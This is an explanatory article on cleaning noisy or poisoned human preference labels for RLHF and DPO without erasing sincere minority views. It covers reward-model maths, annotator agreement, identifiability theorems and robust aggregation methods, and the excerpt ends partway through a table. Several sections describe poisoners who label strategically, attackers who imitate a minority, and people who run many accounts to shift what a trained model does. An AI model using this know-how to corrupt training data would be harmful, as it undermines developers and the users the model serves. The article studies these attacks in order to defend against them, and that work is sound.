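# Filtering noisy or poisoned human preference labels without suppressing minority annotator views

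## How preference labels train a model, and why annotators disagree

Developers of chat assistants train their language models partly on human judgement. An annotator (a crowdworker, a contractor, an expert or an ordinary user) reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. This record is called a preference label, and public datasets contain from a few thousand to more than 200,000 of them. Some labels are wrong because people misclick, hurry or cheat. Others sincerely express a minority view, which is a fairly stable judgement that most other annotators do not share. Developers clean the labels with statistical filters, votes and human reviewers. A rule that catches careless annotators can also catch sincere dissenters, because both disagree with the majority.

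### From a pair of answers to a trained model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two answers to a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Answer A is secular and says "Remember that healing takes time." Answer B is religious and says "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength."

Interfaces collect preferences in different ways. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and, at each turn, choose which of two replies to continue from. They kept a comparison only if the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired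 about 40 contractors to help train a model called InstructGPT and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so a single prompt can add 36 comparisons that all reflect one contractor's taste.

The labels then train a reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the score r. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a predicted choice:

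P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a wider gap moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

Suppose 100 annotators judge the pair about grief, and 80 choose the secular answer (A) while 20 choose the religious one (B). The penalty is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the observed share, 0.8. Then exp(r_A − r_B) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the gap r_A − r_B is ln 4, about 1.39. The 20 dissenting labels keep the gap from growing further. If all 100 annotators had chosen A, the penalty would keep falling as the gap grew, and only the limits of training would stop that growth.

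In practice, hardly any pair gets 100 labels. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, because of cost, so a reward model has to learn how annotators split from many similar prompts. Reward models do seem to learn this. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness labels predicted probabilities that closely matched people's choices on data outside the training set.

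In the last step, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to a weight β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. At the optimum of this objective, the starting odds of answer A over answer B are multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where r is an answer's score. If the model starts with even odds and the secular answer scores ln 4 higher, it gives that answer four times in five when β = 1, but when β = 0.1 the odds become 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one. Real training moves towards this optimum but stops short of it. A view that one annotator in five holds can therefore be represented in the scores at its correct size and still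 almost never appear in what the model writes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the same chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. To do this, it compares each answer's log-probability with that under a reference copy of the model, then applies the same logistic formula to the difference between the two answers' results.

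A view can also be lost before labeling begins, because annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and ran the same everyday prompts through 21 language models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores on two broad dimensions of values. When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases on average. If neither answer shown is religious, a religious annotator's label can't record a preference for a religious answer, and no later processing of the labels can recover it.

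### Why two annotators choose differently

An annotator marks B, the religious answer, as better. There are at least six ways this can come about.

An annotator may have meant to choose answer A and clicked the wrong button, or skimmed both answers at the end of a long shift. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, list lapses of attention, mistakes by participants or administrators, and unclear guidelines as ordinary sources of noise even in simple tasks. Label noise in this sense is any difference between the recorded label and the one the annotator would have chosen with care.

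She may be a spammer, someone who answers without doing the task, usually to earn money faster. If she always clicks right and B was on the right, her label gives no information about grief. A poisoner instead reads carefully and chooses labels to change what the trained model does, for instance by marking every religious answer as better because she wants the assistant to preach. Because a poisoner can be attentive, consistent and fast, checks designed to catch laziness are poorly suited to catching her.

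The instructions may also have been unclear to her. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked contractors to infer what the person who wrote the prompt intended. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive themselves. A careful, devout annotator could pick A under OpenAI's instruction, reasoning that most users did not ask for prayer, and B under the second instruction. Instructions can also change within one project. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

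Then there is the word "helpful". Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers define it for themselves, in the hope that a diverse crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. One worker may take help for a grieving person to mean comfort, and another may take it to mean practical steps. The prompt itself is open too, since "a loss" could be a death, a job or a football match. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, collect real cases of this kind. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and annotators split over which was better. (Such differences of taste and interpretation, rather than mistakes, account for most of the disagreements they examined.)

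Finally, she may believe that faith gets people through grief, and want an assistant that talks about faith. Clarifying the guidelines won't change her label.

A noisy label, a poisoned label and a minority annotator's sincere label can all appear in the data as the same row, with a prompt, two answers and a preference for B. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the same person's other labels, other people's labels on the same pair, a written reason or a second review.

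### Four ways to silence a label

A cleaning procedure can remove a suspect label, downweight it so that it counts less in training, flip it to the opposite choice, or outvote it by merging several people's labels into one (aggregation). All four move the score gap in the same direction, although only removal looks like censorship. The table applies them to the 80/20 split above. The figures follow from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the panels are random draws from the same 100 people.

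| What happens to the 20 labels for B | Weight for A : B | Best-fitting gap | Implied share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stay | 80 : 20 | 1.39 | 80% |
| All count half | 80 : 10 | 2.08 | 89% |
| Ten disappear | 80 : 10 | 2.08 | 89% |
| Ten get flipped | 90 : 10 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Panels of three vote | 90 : 10 | 2.15 | 90% |
| Panels of five vote | 94 : 6 | 2.79 | 94% |
| All disappear or get flipped, or all 100 people take one vote | A only | no finite value | 100% |

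Flipping a label shifts the training data more than removing it, because the flipped label becomes evidence for the other side. Loss corrections have a similar effect without changing any individual record. They assume that a fixed share of labels (the flip rate, ε) is reversed, so with ε set at 20%, they treat an 80/20 split as unanimous. Majority voting also shrinks minority views, although it appears the gentlest method because it doesn't question anyone's reliability. If 20% of annotators hold a view and each label is decided by three randomly chosen annotators, that view determines only about 10% of the final labels.

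Real pipelines combine these methods. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators rate most pairs in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). For each pair, they kept the three ratings closest to each other and took the rounded mean. They dropped the pair if those three ratings spanned more than two points (10% of cases) or if the rounded mean was zero (another 22%). If five people rated the grief pair −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, with the secular answer second, the three closest ratings would be 2, 2 and 3. The pair would enter training as a clear win for the secular answer, with no record that two of the five annotators preferred the other one.

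### How often annotators agree

The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test and who produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports 72% agreement among labelers comparing summaries.

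For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the published figure of about 63% measures how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers, rather than with each other, on some 320 examples. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor. They selected workers by spot-checking the quality of their writing, not by filtering on agreement. Early in the project, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so the majority view in that data was the opinion of a very small group.

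Careful annotators can disagree, so 73% agreement does not mean 27% error. Two people who toss coins agree half the time, and two people drawn at random from a crowd that splits 80/20 agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even if everyone in it is careful and sincere. Agreement would be 73% if every pair of answers split the annotators about 84 to 16, or if just under half of the pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses.

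Agreement is not consistently higher in newer datasets. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 samples, with ties allowed. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 pairs, each rated on a five-point scale by two crowdworkers and two screened experts, and finds that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Scales with a middle option create more ways to disagree, so this figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 73% agreement rate, but expertise clearly did not produce consensus. People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The sample was small and the task specialized, but the result suggests that not every dissenting label reflects a settled conviction.

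The highest published agreement figures need the most careful reading, because removing disagreements raises them. Many datasets report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, in a weighted form that penalizes large differences more than small ones. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings, 0.843 after the team kept only the three closest ratings and dropped pairs with a wide spread, and 0.878 after it also removed near-ties. All three figures come from the same annotators and the same opinions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 over more than 40,000 samples in the successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the same kind of filtering. A kappa of 0.89 computed after filtering for agreement mostly reflects the filtering. Zhang and colleagues calculate 0.389 for the underlying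 HelpSteer2 scores with the discarded disagreements restored, and 0.268 for MultiPref.

Such a calculation is impossible with most preference data. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes one label per comparison as typical, and discards three of MultiPref's four labels to simulate this. *Whose Gold?* notes that few datasets have several annotators per item and keep each annotator's label.

### Error to reduce, or information to keep

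One tradition treats disagreement between annotators as error. It assumes that each item has a right label, which careless or confused annotators obscure. That assumption is sound for many prompts, such as requests for code that can be tested by running it. This view supports majority voting and dropping items on which annotators cannot agree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* argues that a reward model should not train on pairs whose better answer people cannot confidently identify. It notes that reward models trained on older, noisier datasets, including Anthropic's, scored below 60% on a hard test of telling good answers from great ones, where chance is 50%, while a model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to cleaning. The evidence from labels on summaries is also mixed. Taking the most common of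 three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but excluding the workers who agreed least did not help.

The other position holds that some disagreement is legitimate and not a mistake, which Barbara Plank named "human label variation" in 2022. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) describe how researchers first discarded this variation and later used it to improve models. They argue for preserving it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because a model that serves many people ought to reflect their differences. They want developers to recruit annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, and to publish each person's labels instead of a merged one. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had conceded part of this in 2022, when they wrote that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target, and that for text affecting a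 minority group one might give its members' labels more weight.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Xu and colleagues accept that sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults produce real errors, which better training and design can reduce. Kraus and Kroll, who defend keeping disagreement on subjective tasks, reject using every label because some noise is always present. The camps differ on what to do by default with a dissenting label when nobody knows its cause.

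Kraus and Kroll would treat disagreement differently depending on the task. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one answer, so disagreement is error. Classifying a picture allows some honest ambiguity. Judging whether a remark is sexist draws on the annotator's own life and beliefs, so they expect answers to vary and want to keep that variation. They also retell a story about researchers coding violence on television who pursued agreement so hard that their coders agreed on putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series, which few viewers would have done.

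Preference datasets mix all of these tasks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* drops a sample when its three closest ratings span more than two points, and it applies this rule to both programming questions and open conversation. Wang and colleagues attribute such a spread either to the task being "overly subjective" or to annotators missing something important, and the rule discards the sample in either case.

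## What theory says can be told apart from the labels alone

A small example illustrates most of the theory on this question. Many people each give one label to the earlier pair of answers about grief. In world 1, everyone prefers the secular answer A, but each label has a 20% chance of recording the opposite choice by mistake. In world 2, nobody makes mistakes, and one person in five consistently prefers the religious answer B. In both worlds, 80% of the labels are for A and 20% are for B.

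### One anonymous label per person

A developer would be right to treat the B labels as errors in world 1, but doing so in world 2 would delete the view of a fifth of the population. The developer can't tell from the labels which world they are in, because each label independently has an 80% chance of being A in both. Any dataset is therefore equally probable in either world, and collecting more labels would only help the developer estimate the 80% more precisely.

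Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a theorem. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and give each annotator a long-run average m. Three quantities then describe a pair of answers:

- μ, the average of m over all annotators;
- τ, the variance of m between annotators, which they call persistent disagreement;
- α, the share of responses in which the annotator had no strict preference and the interface forced a choice anyway.

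In world 1, everyone has m = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so μ is 0.6 and τ is 0. In world 2, m is +1 for four people in five and −1 for the fifth, so μ is again 0.6, but τ is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. With μ at 0.6, every α up to 0.4 fits the data perfectly, and for each such α, so does every τ up to 0.64 − α.

Any test for telling the two worlds apart is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of them. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the test returns "world 1" with the same probability p in each. Its error probability is 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2. These sum to 1, so they cannot both be below one half.

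The quantity α also allows for the case where 60% of people prefer A and the other 40% don't care, but choose at random because the interface has no "no preference" button. The labels again split 80/20, although nobody prefers B. Adding the button would reveal this.

The theorem assumes only that labels carry no names and that annotators come from a stable population. It doesn't require the Bradley-Terry formula or any other scoring rule. Much real preference data meets both conditions. A developer who sets the flip rate ε to 20% for such data is assuming world 1, which the data cannot confirm. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) make the same point about whole datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*: without annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same preference shares.

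### Asking the same person again

Suppose the developer records who gave each label and shows everyone the grief pair a second time. In world 1, a person's two answers match 68% of the time, because both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are slips (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). In world 2 they always match. Ten people in world 1 would all repeat their first answers only about 2% of the time (0.68¹⁰), so in these pure cases a handful of repeats is enough to tell the two worlds apart.

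The second question can also differ from the first. Suppose another prompt, about a frightening diagnosis, offers the same choice between a secular and a religious answer. In world 1, 4% of people pick the religious answer both times, compared with 20% in world 2. The table shows the arithmetic and also covers a third world, which the next part explains.

| | World 1: slips | World 2: minority view | World 3: attackers |
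|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Two different people agree on the pair | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| One person, asked twice, gives the same answer | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| One person departs from the majority on both related pairs | 4% | 20% | 20% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove a general version of this. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, equals τ/2. The difference is 32% − 32% = 0 in world 1 and 32% − 0% = 32% in world 2, where τ = 0.64.

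The subtraction also works for mixtures of slips and real disagreement, which are more realistic. If one person in five prefers B and everyone slips 10% of the time, 74% of labels favour A, and people asked twice give the same answer 82% of the time. Assuming that everyone slips equally often, a developer can infer the 10% slip rate from the 82%, then correct the 74% for that rate to recover the 80/20 split of views. This doesn't require deciding which individual labels were slips.

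The proof's one demanding condition is that a person's two answers are independent once their view is fixed. Someone who remembers clicking B by mistake may click it again to be consistent, which makes the mistake look like a real view. Someone who changes their mind between sessions creates the opposite error, making a real view look like a mistake. Asking about a related pair instead of repeating the first avoids the memory problem, but the developer must know which pairs depend on the same value. For example, a person might welcome prayer after a death and resent it after a diagnosis. If views on the two prompts were unrelated, only 4% of people in world 2 would disagree with the majority on both, and the minority would look like noise.

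Carelessness can be persistent too. Suppose 60% of annotators read carefully and prefer A, while 40% click at random. The labels split 80/20, people agree with themselves 80% of the time, and 10% depart from the majority on both related pairs. Nobody prefers B, but τ is 0.24 because there is a lasting difference between people who read the answers and people who don't. A spammer who always clicks the right-hand answer is perfectly consistent until the developer swaps the sides. Saravanan and colleagues accept this limit and note that τ may reflect different readings of the instructions as easily as different values.

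Their experiments use only synthetic data generated from their own model. Given 512 anonymous labels per pair, a rule for choosing whether to remove noise, personalize or ask for more information performed near chance. Adding repeats and an option to abstain made the choice reliable. Real annotators are less neatly divided than the simulated ones: *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency in the PluriHarms dataset varies by degrees from person to person, with no gap separating consistent annotators from inconsistent ones. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matches the world 1 figure only by coincidence, since nothing suggests that the paper's pairs split people 80/20.

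### Attackers who answer like the minority

In world 3, four in five annotators sincerely prefer A, and the rest are attackers who answer every pair as a member of world 2's minority would. Their answers are always consistent with their own earlier ones, and they favour the religious answer on both related pairs. No statistic computed from the labels can distinguish worlds 2 and 3, because the complete records of who chose what have the same distribution in both. The argument about p and 1 − p therefore also applies to data that identify each annotator.

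Consistency therefore separates noise from real views, but in the worst case it can't separate real views from a good imitation of them. An attacker who wants something the minority doesn't want has to depart from the minority's answers somewhere, and a filter might detect that. But an attacker who only wants to make the minority look larger can give the same answers as the minority throughout.

Telling worlds 2 and 3 apart takes information from outside the labels, such as verified identities. If one person runs 20 of 100 accounts, checking identities reduces their share from 20% to about 1% (one person in 81). It doesn't reduce the share of 20 real people who each hold one account and act together.

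When a developer recruits annotators at random from all users, attackers can't volunteer, so they appear in the pool only as often as they do in the population. The developer can also compare the labels with survey data about those users. If devout users prefer response B, then 20 B labels out of 100 are expected when 20% of users are devout, but suspicious when only 2% are. Open crowdsourcing sites offer neither protection, because workers choose their own tasks and an unusual pool may just reflect who was online.

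Trusted labels come from a small group of people whom the developer has good reason to believe are sincere. In world 2 about a fifth of a randomly chosen trusted group prefers B, while in world 3 nobody in it does. If B's share were 10% in the trusted group and 20% in the full data, the developer could halve the weight of the B labels without knowing which of them were insincere. The trusted group has to be broad enough to include the minority. Ten people chosen at random will miss a 20% minority entirely about 11% of the time, and a 5% minority about 60% of the time. A trusted group of the developer's own staff may be even worse, because if none of them prefers B, every sincere B label will look like an attack.

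### One score for a divided crowd

Even if the developer has established that world 2 is the real one and keeps every label, training still has to combine the annotators' conflicting preferences into one score per answer.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include an annotator's faith, identity, income and reading of the instructions. The paper proves that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with the other answers.

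The proof assumes unlimited labels, comparisons that cover all pairs of answers evenly, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores. Real datasets compare a few answers within each prompt and rarely compare answers across prompts, so Borda count describes real reward models only approximately. It is still a useful guide to what happens when labels conflict.

Random slips do little damage under this rule. If 20% of labels flip on every pair, every win rate moves towards one half by the same proportion, and the order of the answers stays as it was. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove something broader. When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently, the learned order matches the order of average utility, meaning how good each answer is for people on average. World 1 is close to that case. With plenty of labels, then, leaving random noise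 in the data costs much less than removing a real minority by mistake. (With few labels, noise can still scramble the order.)

Differences in values violate the condition, because Borda count barely reflects how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns from their labels to leave it out, which spares them a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

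*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a numerical example of a similar case. A 90% majority scores one answer 0.5 and another 1. The remaining 10% also score the first 0.5, but find the second offensive and score it −10. The first answer averages 0.5 and the second −0.1, but the second wins about 56% of comparisons and DPO favours it. In another example from the paper, adding a third answer that nobody likes best reverses the order of the other two. A filter that drops comparisons involving one answer can therefore change the ranking of the others.

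Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers correctly by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show a related failure with only two annotators and two answers. For any method and any size of error, there are two annotators whose average reward the method gets wrong by at least that much.

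The reason follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose 60% of the pooled labels from two annotators favour A. Both annotators may prefer A mildly, with a score gap of 0.41 each. Or one may prefer A by 10 while the other prefers B by 1.4, for an average gap of 4.3 in favour of A. Raising the 10 to 20 lifts the average to 9.3 but leaves the labels at 60%, because the first annotator was already choosing A practically every time. The result assumes anonymous labels, which is realistic. Procaccia and colleagues add that the problem can become solvable with enough different answers to compare, although most prompts in preference datasets have only a few.

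Response times could supply some of the missing information about how strong preferences are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together reveal the average preference of an anonymous pool of annotators with different preferences. The proof uses a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce quick choices. It assumes that everyone has the same threshold, though the paper notes that real annotators may differ in caution. A spammer who always clicks the right-hand option quickly would look like an annotator with strong preferences.

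Average utility is not obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and an attacker would have a strong incentive to fake such preferences.

Halpern and colleagues replace the single score with several weighted reward models, so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of people who do. They also prove that one can drop outlying models from such a set with a limited loss of accuracy. The more often a model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, the more of an outlier it is. If every prompt split people the way the grief prompt does, a model of the majority would disagree with a random annotator 20% of the time and a model of the minority 80%. The theorem allows dropping every model that disagrees more than three times as often as the best one, which would remove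 the minority entirely. The accuracy guarantee would still hold, because it covers average error over the whole population and a fifth of people contribute little to that.

### When honest labels may be the minority

Most robust statistics assumes that the majority of data points are honest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) drops that assumption. A share α of the points is honest, and an adversary who has seen those points may choose all the others. (This α is unrelated to the one for indifferent annotators.) When α is one half, no method can guarantee a single good answer, since the dishonest half could be a copy of the honest half shifted elsewhere. The paper's method therefore returns a short list of answers, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. This approach is called list-decodable learning.

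The method gives every data point its own estimate and forces the estimates to stay close together. Bad points that resemble the good ones can shift the result only slightly, and the algorithm removes those that pull hard in another direction or puts them in a separate cluster. For estimating an average, one answer is enough when α is at least 0.51. When α is 0.2, the method returns a list of at most five to ten answers, depending on the user's settings.

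Applied to annotators, the method treats each person's answers to a fixed set of pairs as one data point. In world 2, the list would include one profile close to the majority's and another close to the minority's. In world 3, it would include the same two profiles, but the second would be the attackers'. The method therefore keeps a minority view that a majority vote would lose, but provides no evidence about whether to trust it.

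Charikar and colleagues also show that a few verified data points, roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, are enough to choose from the list. These points have to come from the population the developer wants to learn about, so whoever supplies them determines which profile is chosen. A developer who wants to serve both groups would do better to keep both profiles.

Guarantees are weaker for small groups because the bound on the error grows in proportion to √(log(2/α)/α), which is about 1.1 for a group with 80% of the data, 3.4 for one with 20% and 15 for one with 2%. An adversary can also place a fake group right beside a real one, so the algorithm must either merge the two or risk splitting the real group. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes the lists from earlier algorithms as low in accuracy, and points out that the error remains when trusted data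 is used to choose from them.

Real preference labelling does not come close to meeting these conditions. The result for averages requires at least d/α data points, where d is the number of quantities to estimate. For 100 pairs and a 20% minority, that means at least 500 people who each judge all 100 pairs. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, who mostly labelled different comparisons. The guarantee of a short list also requires a loss function that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Squared error meets this requirement, but the logistic loss used to train reward models does not in general. In an example with logistic loss, Charikar and colleagues call the more general bound that still applies "essentially vacuous".

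*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016), a companion paper on crowdsourcing, describes a method in which a manager personally rates a small number of items. Only a share α of the workers needs to be reliable, and neither the manager's workload nor each worker's grows with the size of the crowd. However, the bound on ratings per worker grows as 1/α³, so it is 64 times higher when a fifth of the workers are reliable than when four-fifths are. The method works well when quality is something the manager can check, but for the two answers about grief, it would make the manager's taste the standard of reliability.

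### Capping each person's influence

A developer can also limit how much any one person can change the result, without deciding whom to trust. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study people who each score a few items out of a very large number, and look for a voting rule in which removing any one voter changes no item's final score by more than a chosen amount L. Under such a rule, F malicious voters can shift an item's score by at most F × L.

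An ordinary average fails this test, and so does the median. If an attacker is the only person to score an item, the attacker's score is both its average and its median. Allouah and colleagues instead choose the final score z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is the score from voter n. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each voter pulls it towards their own score with equal force. One voter who gives an item a score of 1,000 can move it from 0 to L and no further.

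The formula's effect on a minority depends on how many people vote. If 80 people score the religious answer −1, 20 score it +1, and L is 0.1, the formula gives −1, exactly the majority's score, and the 20 dissenters have no effect whether they are sincere or not. Allouah and colleagues have a second formula, a clipped average, that becomes the ordinary average once enough people vote. Here 80 voters would be enough, so the result would be −0.6, which gives the minority its full weight. Their complete algorithm, Mehestan, uses the clipped average to put different people's scores on a common scale, but the median-like formula for the final result. It therefore protects items that few people have scored but lets the majority outvote the minority on popular ones.

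Mehestan provably recovers preferences that everyone shares, but this guarantee doesn't cover the grief example. The paper conjectures that no rule with such a cap can always recover what a majority of active voters agree on. The guarantee also needs many voters when the cap is tight. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, a cap of L = 0.1 requires more than 1,280 people to have scored each item, and halving L doubles that number. In simulations with 150 voters, Mehestan worked with far fewer scores, and a cap of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when all the voters were honest.

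Preference datasets usually record choices instead of scores, and have at most a few labels per item. The cap, L, applies to each account rather than each person, so without identity checks, an attacker with 50 accounts can move a score by 50 × L.

### Removing the reason to misreport

Annotators with sincere views can still have a reason to give false labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is open to strategic voting, so training on pooled labels is too. Suppose 55 people prefer A to B, 45 prefer B to A, and all 100 think a third answer, C, is the worst. A gets 55 votes against B and 100 against C, for a total of 155, and B gets 45 + 100 = 145. If 11 of B's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's total falls to 144 and B comes first. These 11 people hold a real minority view and have given false labels to promote it, so they belong partly to world 2 and partly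 to world 3.

One response is to design a strategyproof training method, meaning one under which nobody gains by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods lack this property. In one of its examples, there are two annotators, and answers have two features, which we can call practical advice and warmth. The first annotator cares only about advice and the second only about warmth. One answer has half a unit of each, and the other has three-quarters of a unit of advice and no warmth. With honest labels, a method that maximizes average satisfaction picks the balanced answer, which gives each annotator 0.5. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth, the method picks the other answer. The first annotator's satisfaction then rises to 0.75, the second's drops to 0, and the average falls to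 0.375. With more annotators, a single strategic one can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can do at least k times worse than the best policy in average satisfaction. Their proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the classic result that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter works badly when the other k − 1 want the opposite, and the two fixed options may both be worthless to everyone. For a team of 40 contractors, the worst case is a fortieth of the achievable satisfaction or less. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this worst case, though a typical team would lose less.

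It helps to require only that annotators gain little by lying, rather than nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a separate reward function to each annotator's labels, take the median of these functions feature by feature, and choose a policy cautiously to allow for estimation error. The most an annotator can gain by lying then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per annotator.

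This guarantee requires the developer to know who gave each label and to have many varied labels from each person. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and the model must be able to produce every combination of those features within fixed limits. The annotators must also represent the population the model will serve. A developer can arrange to record identities and recruit representatively. The other conditions are much harder to meet with neural reward models and free text, where warmth and practical advice don't vary independently. The incentive probably matters more for committed users than for contractors, who are paid by the hour and have little stake in the finished model.

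The median can also ignore how strongly a minority feels. The proof relies on the median of annotators' preferences approaching their average as the group grows, which need not happen when preferences are lopsided. If 80 people slightly favour a secular tone (+0.1 each) and 20 strongly favour a religious one (−1 each), the average is −0.12, which points to the religious answer. The median is +0.1, and it would stay there however strongly the 20 felt.

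## Experiments with randomly flipped labels

Most papers on noisy preference labels share one experimental design. Researchers take an existing dataset, reverse a share of its labels, and train two models on the result, one normally and one with a method meant to resist noise. They test both models on unaltered labels. Since they know which labels they reversed, they can measure how much of the damage the method repaired.

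In a typical experiment of this kind, Xu, Ye and colleagues (*When Human Preferences Flip*, 2025) started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers. They removed pairs whose scores differed by half a point or less, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. They then reversed 10% to 40% of the labels and trained Pythia-1B, a small language model. With 20% of labels reversed, the model trained with ordinary DPO picked the originally preferred answer in 58.6% of test pairs. With 40% reversed, it did so in 51.9%, hardly better than chance. Their own method, FA-DPO, reached 69.8% and 70.8% respectively.

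The flips damaged ordinary DPO more than the theory of random slips would lead one to expect. One reason is that each pair had only one label, so slips had little chance to average out. Another is that the researchers flipped labels by a rule, using a formula to score each pair on features such as answer length and reversing every pair that scored above a threshold. The experiment also contained almost no minority views for a method to harm, because GPT-4 had supplied the original judgements and the researchers had already discarded the close pairs, on which sincere people are most likely to differ.

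### Correcting the loss for an assumed flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed robust DPO in 2024. It needs one number from the developer, the flip rate ε. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary DPO penalty for a label that records answer w as better than answer l. Robust DPO replaces it with

[(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the effect of random flips on average. If w really is better, the label is right with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. Averaging the formula over these two cases cancels the L(l, w) terms and leaves L(w, l) with a weight of ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. With enough labels, training on flipped data has the same target as training on clean data.

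By the same algebra, when people disagree and a share p of the labels favours A, the corrected loss weights A by (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and B by (1 − p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε at 0.2, the 80/20 split over the two answers about grief becomes 0.6/0.6 = 100% for the secular answer and 0% for the religious one. The table compares this with label smoothing, an older remedy that adds ε L(l, w) to the penalty where robust DPO subtracts it, and does not divide by 1 − 2ε.

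| Recorded share for B | Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 0% | −17% |
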